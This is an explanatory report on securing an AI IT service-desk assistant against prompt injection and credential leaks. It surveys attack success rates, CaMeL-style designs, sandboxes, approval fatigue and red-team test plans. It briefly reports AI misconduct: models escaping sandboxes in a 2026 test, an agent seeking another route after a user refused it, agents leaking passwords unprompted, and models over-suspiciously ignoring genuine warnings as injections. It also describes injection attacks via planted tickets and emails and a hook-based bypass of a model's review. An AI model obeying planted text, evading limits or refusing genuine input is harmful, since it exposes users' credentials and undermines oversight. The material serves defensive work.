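Training can also make a model too suspicious. 鲍 writes in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report, that OpenAI found its models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection attack. At the service desk, such a model might ignore a genuine warning from the directory because it looked planted.

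Training a model to rank instructions only helps if each piece of text is given the right rank. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's system card, but the card also reports one situation in which it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this situation as text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the model's differences from its predecessor.

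The likely reason is that pasted text is part of the user's message. If a technician pastes a stranger's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the email arrives with the technician's authority. The company could provide a separate box for pasted material and have the software label its contents as data. The assistant's developers could make the same mistake with every ticket if they put emails in the part of the context meant for the user's message. Tickets should go in as data, like search results.

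### Scanning the output for credentials

An output scanner searches the model's replies for credentials and either redacts them or blocks the reply. It also has to check tool requests and links, since an attacker can use those to send data out. There are three common ways to recognise credentials, each of which works best on a different type.

Pattern matching relies on the fixed formats that many companies use for their keys. The identifier of a long-term Amazon access key, for example, has 20 characters and starts with AKIA. Matching is fast and causes few false alarms when the format is distinctive. But passwords have no standard format. An attacker can also get round a pattern by having the model alter the key's text, as Microsoft did in its test on Claude Code.

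A scanner can instead look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A string that repeats one letter scores 0, and a random 40-character token made of the digits and the letters a to f usually scores about 3.7. Developers' tools also identify each saved change to a program with 40 such characters, so a scanner that flags the token will flag those harmless codes as well.

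Entropy works badly for passwords that people choose. A string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so short passwords score low. "Summer2026!" scores 3.1, and so does "workstation", a word that an IT assistant probably uses every day.

With exact matching, the scanner compares the output with a list of the company's real credentials. This method causes hardly any false alarms for long secrets and can recognise passwords that follow no pattern. It misses secrets that the model has disguised and credentials that nobody put on the list, such as an emergency password on a forgotten wiki page. The list would be valuable to a thief, so the scanner should store one-way fingerprints rather than the credentials themselves.

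A company would do best to use exact matching for its administrators' passwords and patterns for API keys. Either method delays the answer slightly. Chat software often shows a reply while the model is still producing it, so the scanner has to hold back some text. Otherwise, half a password could appear on the screen before the scanner finds a match.

Output scanners don't stop misuse such as an unwanted request to reset p.shah's account, because the request contains no secret. But unlike input filters, they can catch leaks that no attacker caused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused data exfiltration in 4.3 per cent of these tests. With a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate was 4.5 per cent, although the same policy cut the rate for its predecessor,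 GPT-5.6 Sol, from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. The tests may not have included any planted instructions for an input filter to find.

### How well current models resist

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems. A single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92 per cent.

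If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The measured figure was lower, which suggests that some of the situations tested were very hard to attack and others quite easy. The average doesn't show this variation, and the company needs to know how hard its own assistant is to attack.

The models of 2026 do much better. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

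| Model | Setting | Attacks | How the rate is counted | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | An attacker that adapts | Apparently per attempt, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | Planted text in 129 scenarios | Across all scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | Gray Swan's test | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Outside content | OpenAI's automated attacker | Per attempt | 0.21% |
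| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use | A fixed set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Outside content | OpenAI's automated attacker | Per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Outside content | OpenAI's automated attacker | Per attempt | 4.20% |

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's site, cites Anthropic's system card for the Fable 5 figure and gives 2.09 per cent for the older Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the Opus 5 results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests.

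The headline about Opus 5 overstates the result. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything the browser might encounter, zero successful attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The Decoder notes that the result applies to Anthropic's own software. A company that builds an assistant on the same model should check which of the safeguards it gets.

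By OpenAI's figures, Astra is much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, which let through 3.77 per cent of attacks in the internal test and 27.0 per cent within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's. However, OpenAI trained and tested Astra with GPT-Red's attacks, so Astra may have been better prepared for the internal test than for a malicious email from a stranger. Gray Swan's attacks come from outside the company, but they are fixed, so they don't adapt when Astra refuses them. The table doesn't reliably show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra, because the two Gray Swan results may come from different selections of attacks.

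In another OpenAI test, an agent could reach a simulated message board whose messages urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time. Astra never followed them, though it still interacted with the board in 27 per cent of trials.

Cheaper models are often less resistant, which matters for a service desk that makes 2,000 calls a day. According to 鲍, paying ChatGPT users get GPT-6 Sol and free users get GPT-6 Luna. In OpenAI's internal test, about one attack in 24 worked on Luna and one in 480 on Astra. The gap may be narrowing elsewhere. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress with Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

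A public challenge gives some evidence from outside the laboratories. People tried about 6,000 times to make an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 leak the contents of a secrets file, and nobody succeeded. Its prompt included an instruction never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email's contents. If the attempts were independent, the result would suggest a true success rate below about one in 2,000.

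The same model did far worse in other tests. VentureBeat reports one in which a single attempt against Opus 4.6 worked 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards, and the model often leaked secrets in the direct-prompt contests. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence for another, even with the same model. Willison thinks the developers' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against any system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The company can usually reverse a reset of an ordinary account, but it may never recover data that an attacker copies with administrator rights.

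### Attackers who adapt

Tests with fixed attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them, and most failed. Because the defender has to choose a defence first, the attacker can study it and keep changing the attack until something works.

This is strong evidence against relying on a filter just because it did well in its maker's tests. Filters can still help. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with an attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 per cent with the old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The old safeguards barely helped, so the choice of filter matters a good deal. According to PYMNTS, even a rate of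 about 1 per cent is a meaningful risk.

VentureBeat reports a bigger effect in a later browser test. Attacks on Opus 4.8 worked 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. At those rates, an attacker would need about three attempts on average without safeguards and 200 with them. Someone who has to send 200 emails to the same help address is more likely to be noticed, and may choose an easier target.

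A persistent attacker can still get past the extra layer. In the Opus 4.6 test, the chance that at least one attack had worked by the 200th attempt was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If an attacker practised on another copy of the product, the company would receive only the email that worked.

Schneier, who expressed strong doubts about these defences in his essay with Raghavan, has also noted the improvement, in a post titled *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both statements can be true because a developer can keep reducing the success rate of known attacks without being able to show that no other attack would work.

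The service desk's owner can use these figures in the attack tree, but only as the low end of a range. The tree for the redesigned reset assumed a 20 per cent chance that the model would follow a planted email, which put the attacker's chance of taking over p.shah's account at about six in 10,000. With OpenAI's 0.21 per cent for Astra, that falls to about six in a million. The 0.21 per cent might be reasonable for a stranger who sends one known attack, but 20 per cent could be closer for someone who has practised on the same model.

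## System designs that limit a manipulated model

Filters and training let some attacks through, so the service desk's owner should assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in a planted email, and work out what the rest of the system would still prevent. The credential broker would block a reset of an administrator's account, but it would still send p.shah an unwanted reset link. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

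### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick test. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers harmful actions.

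The service-desk assistant has all three properties, even after the redesign. It reads strangers' emails, starts resets in the staff directory through the broker, and sends replies. The company could remove A by accepting requests only from logged-in employees, but then employees who are locked out couldn't ask for help. Removing B would limit the assistant to answering from public help pages and leave every reset to the IT staff. To remove C, the company could have a person approve each reply and reset the assistant drafts, but with 500 tickets a day this would take over four hours a day, even at 30 seconds per ticket.

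An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. For example, it might research a fault on the public web, then lose its outgoing connections before it opens any internal files. Any planted text it read on the web would still be in its context, but it could no longer send the files anywhere.

Two properties are sometimes enough for harm. For example, an assistant might answer strangers from public help pages and be able to email staff, but have no private data and no access to the directory. A planted ticket could still make it send an administrator a link to a fake login page from the help desk's own address. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B should be unable to affect anything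 important. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". By Ayzenberg's reading, the company's mail system counts as sensitive, so the assistant has all three properties. The rule then covers this case, but a team has to recognise that something as ordinary as email is a sensitive system.

An attack can also succeed with only A and B. If an assistant can only show answers to technicians, planted text might make it tell one of them that an auditor needs the emergency password by email. The technician would then send the password, which the assistant couldn't do itself. Meta treats misleading answers as less serious and outside the rule, which is hard to accept when the answer concerns an administrator's password. The rule also doesn't cover agents' own mistakes, and coding agents with only B and C have leaked passwords without any attacker.

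### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each of their patterns restricts what an agent can do.

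| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results; text in the request itself can cause a wrong choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own document |
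| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without reading the data; another reads the data and has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to read data | Change the values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

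Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a colleague. With a fixed plan, the assistant reads the calendar and emails that one person. Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation can change the text of the email, but they can't add another email or recipient.

Fixing only the choice of tools gives weaker protection. In another of Beurer-Kellner's examples, an assistant that tidies files commits to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

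A fixed plan has to come from a trustworthy request, but at the service desk an emailed ticket is both the request and the untrusted text. The company can solve this by writing the plan itself. A model without tools would read each ticket and return a username and one label from a short list, such as "lockout", "printer" or "other". Ordinary software would then check the username and run the steps for that label.

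Planted text could still produce the wrong label or username, so p.shah might get an unwanted link. But the text couldn't make the assistant search the wiki for a password or put one in a reply. Replies would come from templates instead of being tailored to each ticket, and the IT staff would have to handle every ticket labelled "other".

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Logged-in employees and technicians make more varied requests, and a fixed list of labels would frustrate them. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a more flexible design that combines the dual-model and code-writing patterns with a record of where every piece of data came from.

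Suppose a technician types, "Email the server outage guide to the contractor who opened ticket 4127." The planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

```
ticket  = get_ticket(4127)
address = quarantined_model("Find the contractor's email address", ticket)
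guide   = read_wiki("server outages")
send_email(to=address, body=guide)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.

1. It fetches the ticket and labels it as coming from an outsider.
2. It passes the ticket to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
3. It labels the address as derived from the ticket.
4. It fetches the guide and labels it as readable only by IT staff.
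5. Before it sends the email, it checks the labels against a written policy.

The labels are called capabilities. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, they record a value's sources and who may read it. When the program computes a value z from x and y, the new value takes on the sources of both and keeps only the readers they share:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

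readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A policy for email might require every recipient to be among the readers of the body.

Suppose the ticket contains a hidden instruction to return the attacker's address, and the quarantined model obeys it. Under the dual-model pattern, the email goes to the attacker even though the planning model never reads the instruction. Willison (2025), who proposed the pattern in 2023, admits in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it has no defence against this. In CaMeL, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the technician to approve it, because the attacker isn't among the guide's permitted readers. Any emergency password still in the guide therefore stays inside the company.

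The genuine contractor isn't among the readers either, so the interpreter would also stop the legitimate email.

### What CaMeL's guarantee covers

Planted text can't make CaMeL call a tool in a way the program doesn't provide for, and CaMeL blocks any call that the policy forbids. This holds even if the quarantined model follows every instruction it reads, provided that the request is trustworthy and the policies and interpreter are correct.

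In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) criticise CaMeL's assumption that the user's request is trustworthy. If a technician pastes a stranger's email into the request, the email's text goes directly to the planning model. CaMeL also doesn't check whether an answer is misleading, so a summary might still repeat a planted instruction to its reader.

An attacker can also plant a value that determines which part of the program runs, which researchers call branch steering. For example, if the program starts a reset whenever someone reports a lockout in a ticket, the attacker can trigger a reset just by reporting one.

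Data tracking gives little protection when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to read a file and make the payment described in it. If an attacker has replaced the file's contents, the agent is still following the user's instruction when it makes the wrong payment. A technician who tells the assistant to "do what ticket 4127 asks" creates the same problem.

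Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the interpreter. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if the program changes it because of a secret. But leaving a variable unchanged can also reveal a secret, and CaMeL doesn't add the label in that case. The software that retries failed programs can also leak secrets because it runs outside the tracking. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. These leaks show that CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than it appears, though they are probably hard to exploit in practice because an attacker who can only plant text can't write the program.

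Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a similar check on tool calls that looked for email recipients in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the real tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". Only three of 576 attacks got past that system, but all three changed a password.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

In tests, fixed plans have usually reduced usefulness much more than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected. They thought an email assistant would lose little, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. Most tests use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work, with attacks planted in the data.

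Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of tasks in its original evaluation. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 30.0 per cent with CaMeL and 63.5 per cent undefended. In *Kairos* (2026), one agent completed 87.0 per cent of tasks undefended and 40.4 per cent under CaMeL with its policies on. CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on that agent from 28.3 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

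CaMeL's policies seem to account for much of its loss in task completion. When Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7 per cent of them with its policies off and 37.5 per cent with them on. The remaining loss comes partly from the model having to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

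Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on a different set of professional tasks. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The benefit is also harder to measure on strong models. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so CaMeL could only make it less useful there. They warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the attacks were fixed and adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in other tests. CaMeL is worth the loss of usefulness mainly if the company fears attacks that nobody has tried yet.

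CaMeL is slower too. Tallam and Miller estimate, based on older models, that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails. That delay is acceptable when handling a ticket but annoying in a chat.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The summary included an instruction that had been planted in the database. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

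Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points. The service desk would need a similar defence if the company moved its reset tool to a separate agent.

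CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the planning model's program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path that a run could take, then tests the map against rules about the whole run. For the service desk, one rule might be

AG(admin_reset ⇒ approved)

which means that on every path, at every point, an administrator's reset happens only if someone has approved it. If any path breaks the rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. This saves the company from paying for a long task that the policy would block at the last step. CaMeL still has to check rules that depend on actual values, such as an email address, as the program runs.

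Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI on an interpreter whose security properties they had proved with the proof checker Lean. Its planning model can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance, such as the payment details in a file. With its checks always on, RANDORI completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both on the task of paying whatever a file requests. Marking data as trusted in advance is also a weakness, because the planning model could trust too much.

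*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes the whole plan in advance, including its branches, and a quarantined model describes the screenshots. An administrator's console is probably a harder setting for this than a ticket queue, because the console can change in ways that are hard to anticipate.

### Limits on outgoing connections

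An agent that can run its own commands may bypass its tools, so its network access also needs limits. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends blocking every connection by default and allowing only a few named destinations, usually including the model provider. Rules based on IP addresses aren't enough, because outside services change theirs. If a task needs the open internet, the traffic should go through a proxy (a program that relays and inspects it) and require approval.

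*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents behind a proxy that allowed 205 domains. A firewall rejected any connection that tried to bypass the proxy. Before each test, the researchers tried to bypass these limits, for example by using numerical addresses, unusual ports or programs started by other programs. They also checked that permitted connections still worked. A company could run the same checks, since a faulty firewall rule may look fine until somebody tests it.

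Even a correct list of allowed domains can let data out, as EchoLeak showed. The 205 domains include GitHub's package registry, where anyone with an account can publish. If planted text gave an agent the attacker's login for such a site, the agent might be able to upload a secret there.

The service desk's software needs to connect to only a handful of systems, so a strict list of allowed connections would hardly disrupt its work. The list wouldn't stop the assistant from putting a password in an ordinary email reply, though, because the mail server has to be on it. Coding agents benefit more, but developers would have to request access to each new site they need. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, found only one paper on outgoing-connection limits, so there is little research on how well they work.

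### Isolated environments

A sandbox limits the damage a manipulated agent can do on the machine where it runs. The strongest designs keep credentials out of the sandbox instead of telling the agent not to access them. In *Aegis OS* (2026), files in the user's home folder that hold credentials don't exist inside the sandbox, even if the developer saved them in an unusual place. The system also clears the environment variables before it starts a program, and it sends outgoing traffic through a proxy that identifies the calling agent.

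Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that sandboxing the code of an agent that analyses databases would not make the agent less useful. But the agent could still leak data through its answers, because the sandbox has to let it query the database. Similarly, a sandbox around the service desk's software wouldn't stop an unwanted reset, because the sandbox has to allow resets.

Sandboxes can also fail. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a July 2026 security test in which models escaped their sandboxes, at first through an environment that the sandboxes shared. Those models were doing hacking tasks with their safety filters switched off, so an IT assistant is much less likely to try to escape.

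### Do people read what they approve?

Many of these designs ask a person to decide when software can't, but evidence suggests that people often approve requests without reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people who use AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. The sample is tiny, but people are unlikely to exaggerate how careless they are.

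*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't show what would happen. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file does. Because all the reports involve damage, they can't show how often approval prevents it.

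Users who approve every request don't necessarily trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests they may instead be acting out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Refusing requests didn't always help. After one interviewee refused several, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

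The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents that track data flows need less human intervention, because they can look for a way to finish the task within the existing policy. Users could also approve a whole plan at once, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most products still ask about one command at a time and show only the raw command.

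Approving each step separately can also fail because steps that are harmless on their own can combine to cause harm. An administrator might approve a new phone number for p.shah and later a reset link, without noticing that together they give the account to whoever holds that phone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences.

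Before anyone approves a reset of an administrator's account, the screen should show which account would change, who requested it and how the company confirmed that person's identity. Ordinary software should take these facts from the company's records. If the model writes them instead, an attacker who controls the model can also influence the person approving the reset.

### What each design costs

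The table compares designs that researchers have tested on AgentDojo.

| Design | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing the set of tools in advance (*The Same Zero*) | 86.6% | 25.0% | 0% |
| CaMeL with policies (*Kairos*) | 87.0% | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| Kairos | 87.0% | 84.6% | 1.3% |
| CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini (*AgentSys*) | 63.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
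| AgentSys on GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Kairos and AgentSys seem to protect nearly as well as CaMeL with almost no loss of usefulness. AgentSys does this partly by keeping the details of each subtask out of the main agent's memory. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for its own system, which let through four of 629 attacks and completed 60.8 per cent of ordinary tasks, while CaMeL let through none and completed 29.9 per cent.

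But the researchers who built these systems also ran the comparisons, and AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the defence. *The Same Zero* shows how a low rate can mislead. An agent protected only by firmer instructions resisted every attack in the researchers' own tests, because the model happened to refuse them, but 1.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. CaMeL's low rate has a stronger basis, because in about two-thirds of Garby's banking cases the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include, so it would fail however persuasive the planted text was.

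Simple measures can give the service desk much of this protection because its work is so repetitive. For emailed tickets, the company should use fixed labels and templates, with a short list of permitted connections. Logged-in employees make more varied requests, so something like CaMeL, which uses two models and an interpreter, may be worth using for them, but probably only when a request combines outside text with private data.

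Coding agents are harder to restrict because they often have to read an error message before deciding what to do next. Fixing their plan in advance would make them much less useful, so the company has to rely more on the sandbox, the connection limits and keeping administrators' credentials off the machine.

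## Testing, monitoring, incident response and responsibility

The redesigned service desk has a credential broker, fixed labels for emailed tickets and a short list of permitted connections. Each of these works only if it is set up correctly, and a threat model describes the system people think they built, which may differ from the real one. The company can check the setup by attacking a copy of the assistant before staff use it and monitoring the real one afterwards.

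### A test plan for the service desk

The test copy should have the same model, prompts, tools and broker as the real assistant, but a staff directory of invented people. The team puts a different fake administrator credential in each place where a real one could end up. If one appears in a reply, the team knows where it came from.

| Where the fake is | How the testers try to get it | What a leak would mean |
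| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Questions typed by an ordinary employee | The model can't protect a password that somebody pastes there |
| Wiki page | A ticket on the same subject as the page | The search ignores the sender's permissions |
| Tool result | A reset that fails with an error message | The broker passes on raw output |
| Server's environment variables | A ticket that asks for the server's settings | The model has a tool that can read them |
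| Stored memory | A question from a different employee | Notes pass from one user to another |
| Log | A request for details of old tickets | The model has a tool that can search the log |
| Vault | All of the above | The broker lets credentials out |

A fake password in the system prompt can still be useful after the redesign. The redesign keeps real passwords out of the prompt, but somebody pasted one into the staff chatbot's prompt before, and it could happen again.

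For each place, the testers make direct attempts through the chat page and indirect ones through emails, attachments and wiki edits. Sotiropoulos recommends basing the attacks on the threat model. For example, if the threat model lists uploaded PDFs as a way in, the testers should hide instructions in PDFs.

The team should count disclosure and misuse separately, and record how far each attempt got. For disclosure, they note whether the fake credential entered the context, whether the model output it and whether it left the system. For misuse, they note whether the model requested a forbidden action, whether the broker allowed it and whether it took effect. If the model requests an administrator's reset and the broker blocks it, the broker has worked, but the team has learned that an attacker can manipulate the model.

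An exact search can miss the fake credential if it is disguised, so a person or a second program also has to try to reconstruct it from the replies.

Tests should cover the software around a model as well as the model itself. *AI-powered Honeypots, GitHub Action Canaries, Microsoft’s Agentic Security Scanner*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, describes an experiment in which Nick Frichette and Ryan Simon of the monitoring company Datadog tested a Claude Code add-on that steals GitHub tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the add-on as malicious and blocked it. Frichette and Simon then added commands that the surrounding software ran before the model reviewed the add-on, and the attack succeeded.

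The most useful test of misuse bypasses the model. A tester sends requests straight to the broker, as if an attacker controlled all of the model's output, and tries to reset an administrator's credentials, reset one account twice or redirect a link. The broker's rules are ordinary software and produce the same result each time, so a refusal from the broker is much stronger evidence of protection than a refusal from the model. If the broker refuses every kind of request that could affect an administrator's account, it hardly matters how easily prompts can manipulate the model.

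Human reviewers need testing too. Sotiropoulos recommends regularly measuring how accurately they judge an AI system's output. The company could occasionally add a fake request to the administrator resets that need approval and see whether anyone refuses it.

The team should also run a few hundred real tickets, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass all the security tests. They should repeat the tests whenever the model, a prompt or a tool changes. A yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, is too infrequent on its own. The company should ask its provider to keep it on one version of the model, because otherwise the model may change without the company knowing it needs to retest.

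### What zero leaks proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and the model never leaks the fake. If its true leak rate were p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n attempts would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a team makes n test attempts without a leak, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 1 per cent after 300 attempts without a leak and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

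Even a 1 per cent leak rate would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 63 per cent chance of success. One leak in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the estimated leak rate to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to 2.1 per cent. The team should trace and fix the fault behind even a single leaked administrator password, however low the estimated rate.

If the old prompt leaks in none of 300 attempts and the new one leaks in three of 300, the company should hold back the new prompt until somebody understands the three leaks, even though a statistician might call the result inconclusive. If the two prompts were equally safe, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance that three leaks would all fall on the new one.

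Testing seven places with 300 direct and 300 indirect attempts each takes 4,200 runs. At four model calls per run, that is 16,800 calls, or about eight days of the service desk's normal traffic. A company could reasonably run the full set when it adopts a new model and a smaller set when it changes the wording.

As in the attack tree, the attempts may not be independent. Suppose the 300 consist of 30 different attacks, each repeated ten times. A common correction for the overlap is

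effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 55, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to 5.5. The team can't calculate ρ from a test with no leaks, so they have to guess it or use more varied attacks.

### Why an adaptive attacker is different

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average leak rate for the kinds of attack tested. An attacker doesn't choose attacks at random from the testers' collection, so the bound doesn't cover the attacker's success rate.

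Suppose one unusual style of request always causes a leak, and makes up one in 1,000 of the attacks the testers might think of. The average leak rate is then 0.1 per cent, well within the limit. The chance that 300 random attempts all miss that style is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The testers would therefore probably report a clean result, but an attacker who had found the style elsewhere could cause a leak with one message.

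A better test treats a whole campaign as a single trial. The company hires skilled testers, gives each 200 messages and lets them adapt after every refusal. If 60 testers work independently and all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate for a tester of that skill with that many messages below about 5 per cent. That looks weaker than 1 per cent, but it is closer to measuring the risk the company cares about. It still doesn't cover better attackers, larger budgets or next year's techniques. Sixty testers are also expensive, and running one attacking program 60 times is a poor substitute because every run would miss the same attacks.

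Testing the model is therefore a good way to find faults, but passing those tests is weak evidence of safety. The company can put more trust in a test showing that the credential never enters the context.

### Logging without storing secrets

After an attack, investigators need to know what the model read and did. The simplest way to record this is to save every conversation in full, but that also saves any passwords the conversations contain.

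Sotiropoulos advises recording details such as times and session numbers, and leaving out full prompts and replies unless the company has anonymised them or needs them for troubleshooting. For retrieved documents, the advice is to log their identifiers. This works well for the service desk, because the tickets and wiki pages already exist elsewhere. An entry might contain

- the time, the ticket number and who sent it
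- the versions of the model and system prompt
- the identifier and version of each wiki page retrieved
- each tool request, and whether the broker allowed it
- where the reply went

An investigator can use these to rebuild most of what the model read, if nobody has deleted the ticket or the old version of the page. The exact output is harder to recover, because the model may produce something different the second time. The company could blank out known credentials and then keep the full text for a few weeks in an encrypted store that two people have to open together.

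Even short log entries can contain secrets. Sotiropoulos suggests logging the search terms used to find documents, but if an employee tells the assistant that the password "Summer2026!" has stopped working, the assistant may include the password in its search, and the log would then record it. The company should run its credential scanner on log entries before saving them.

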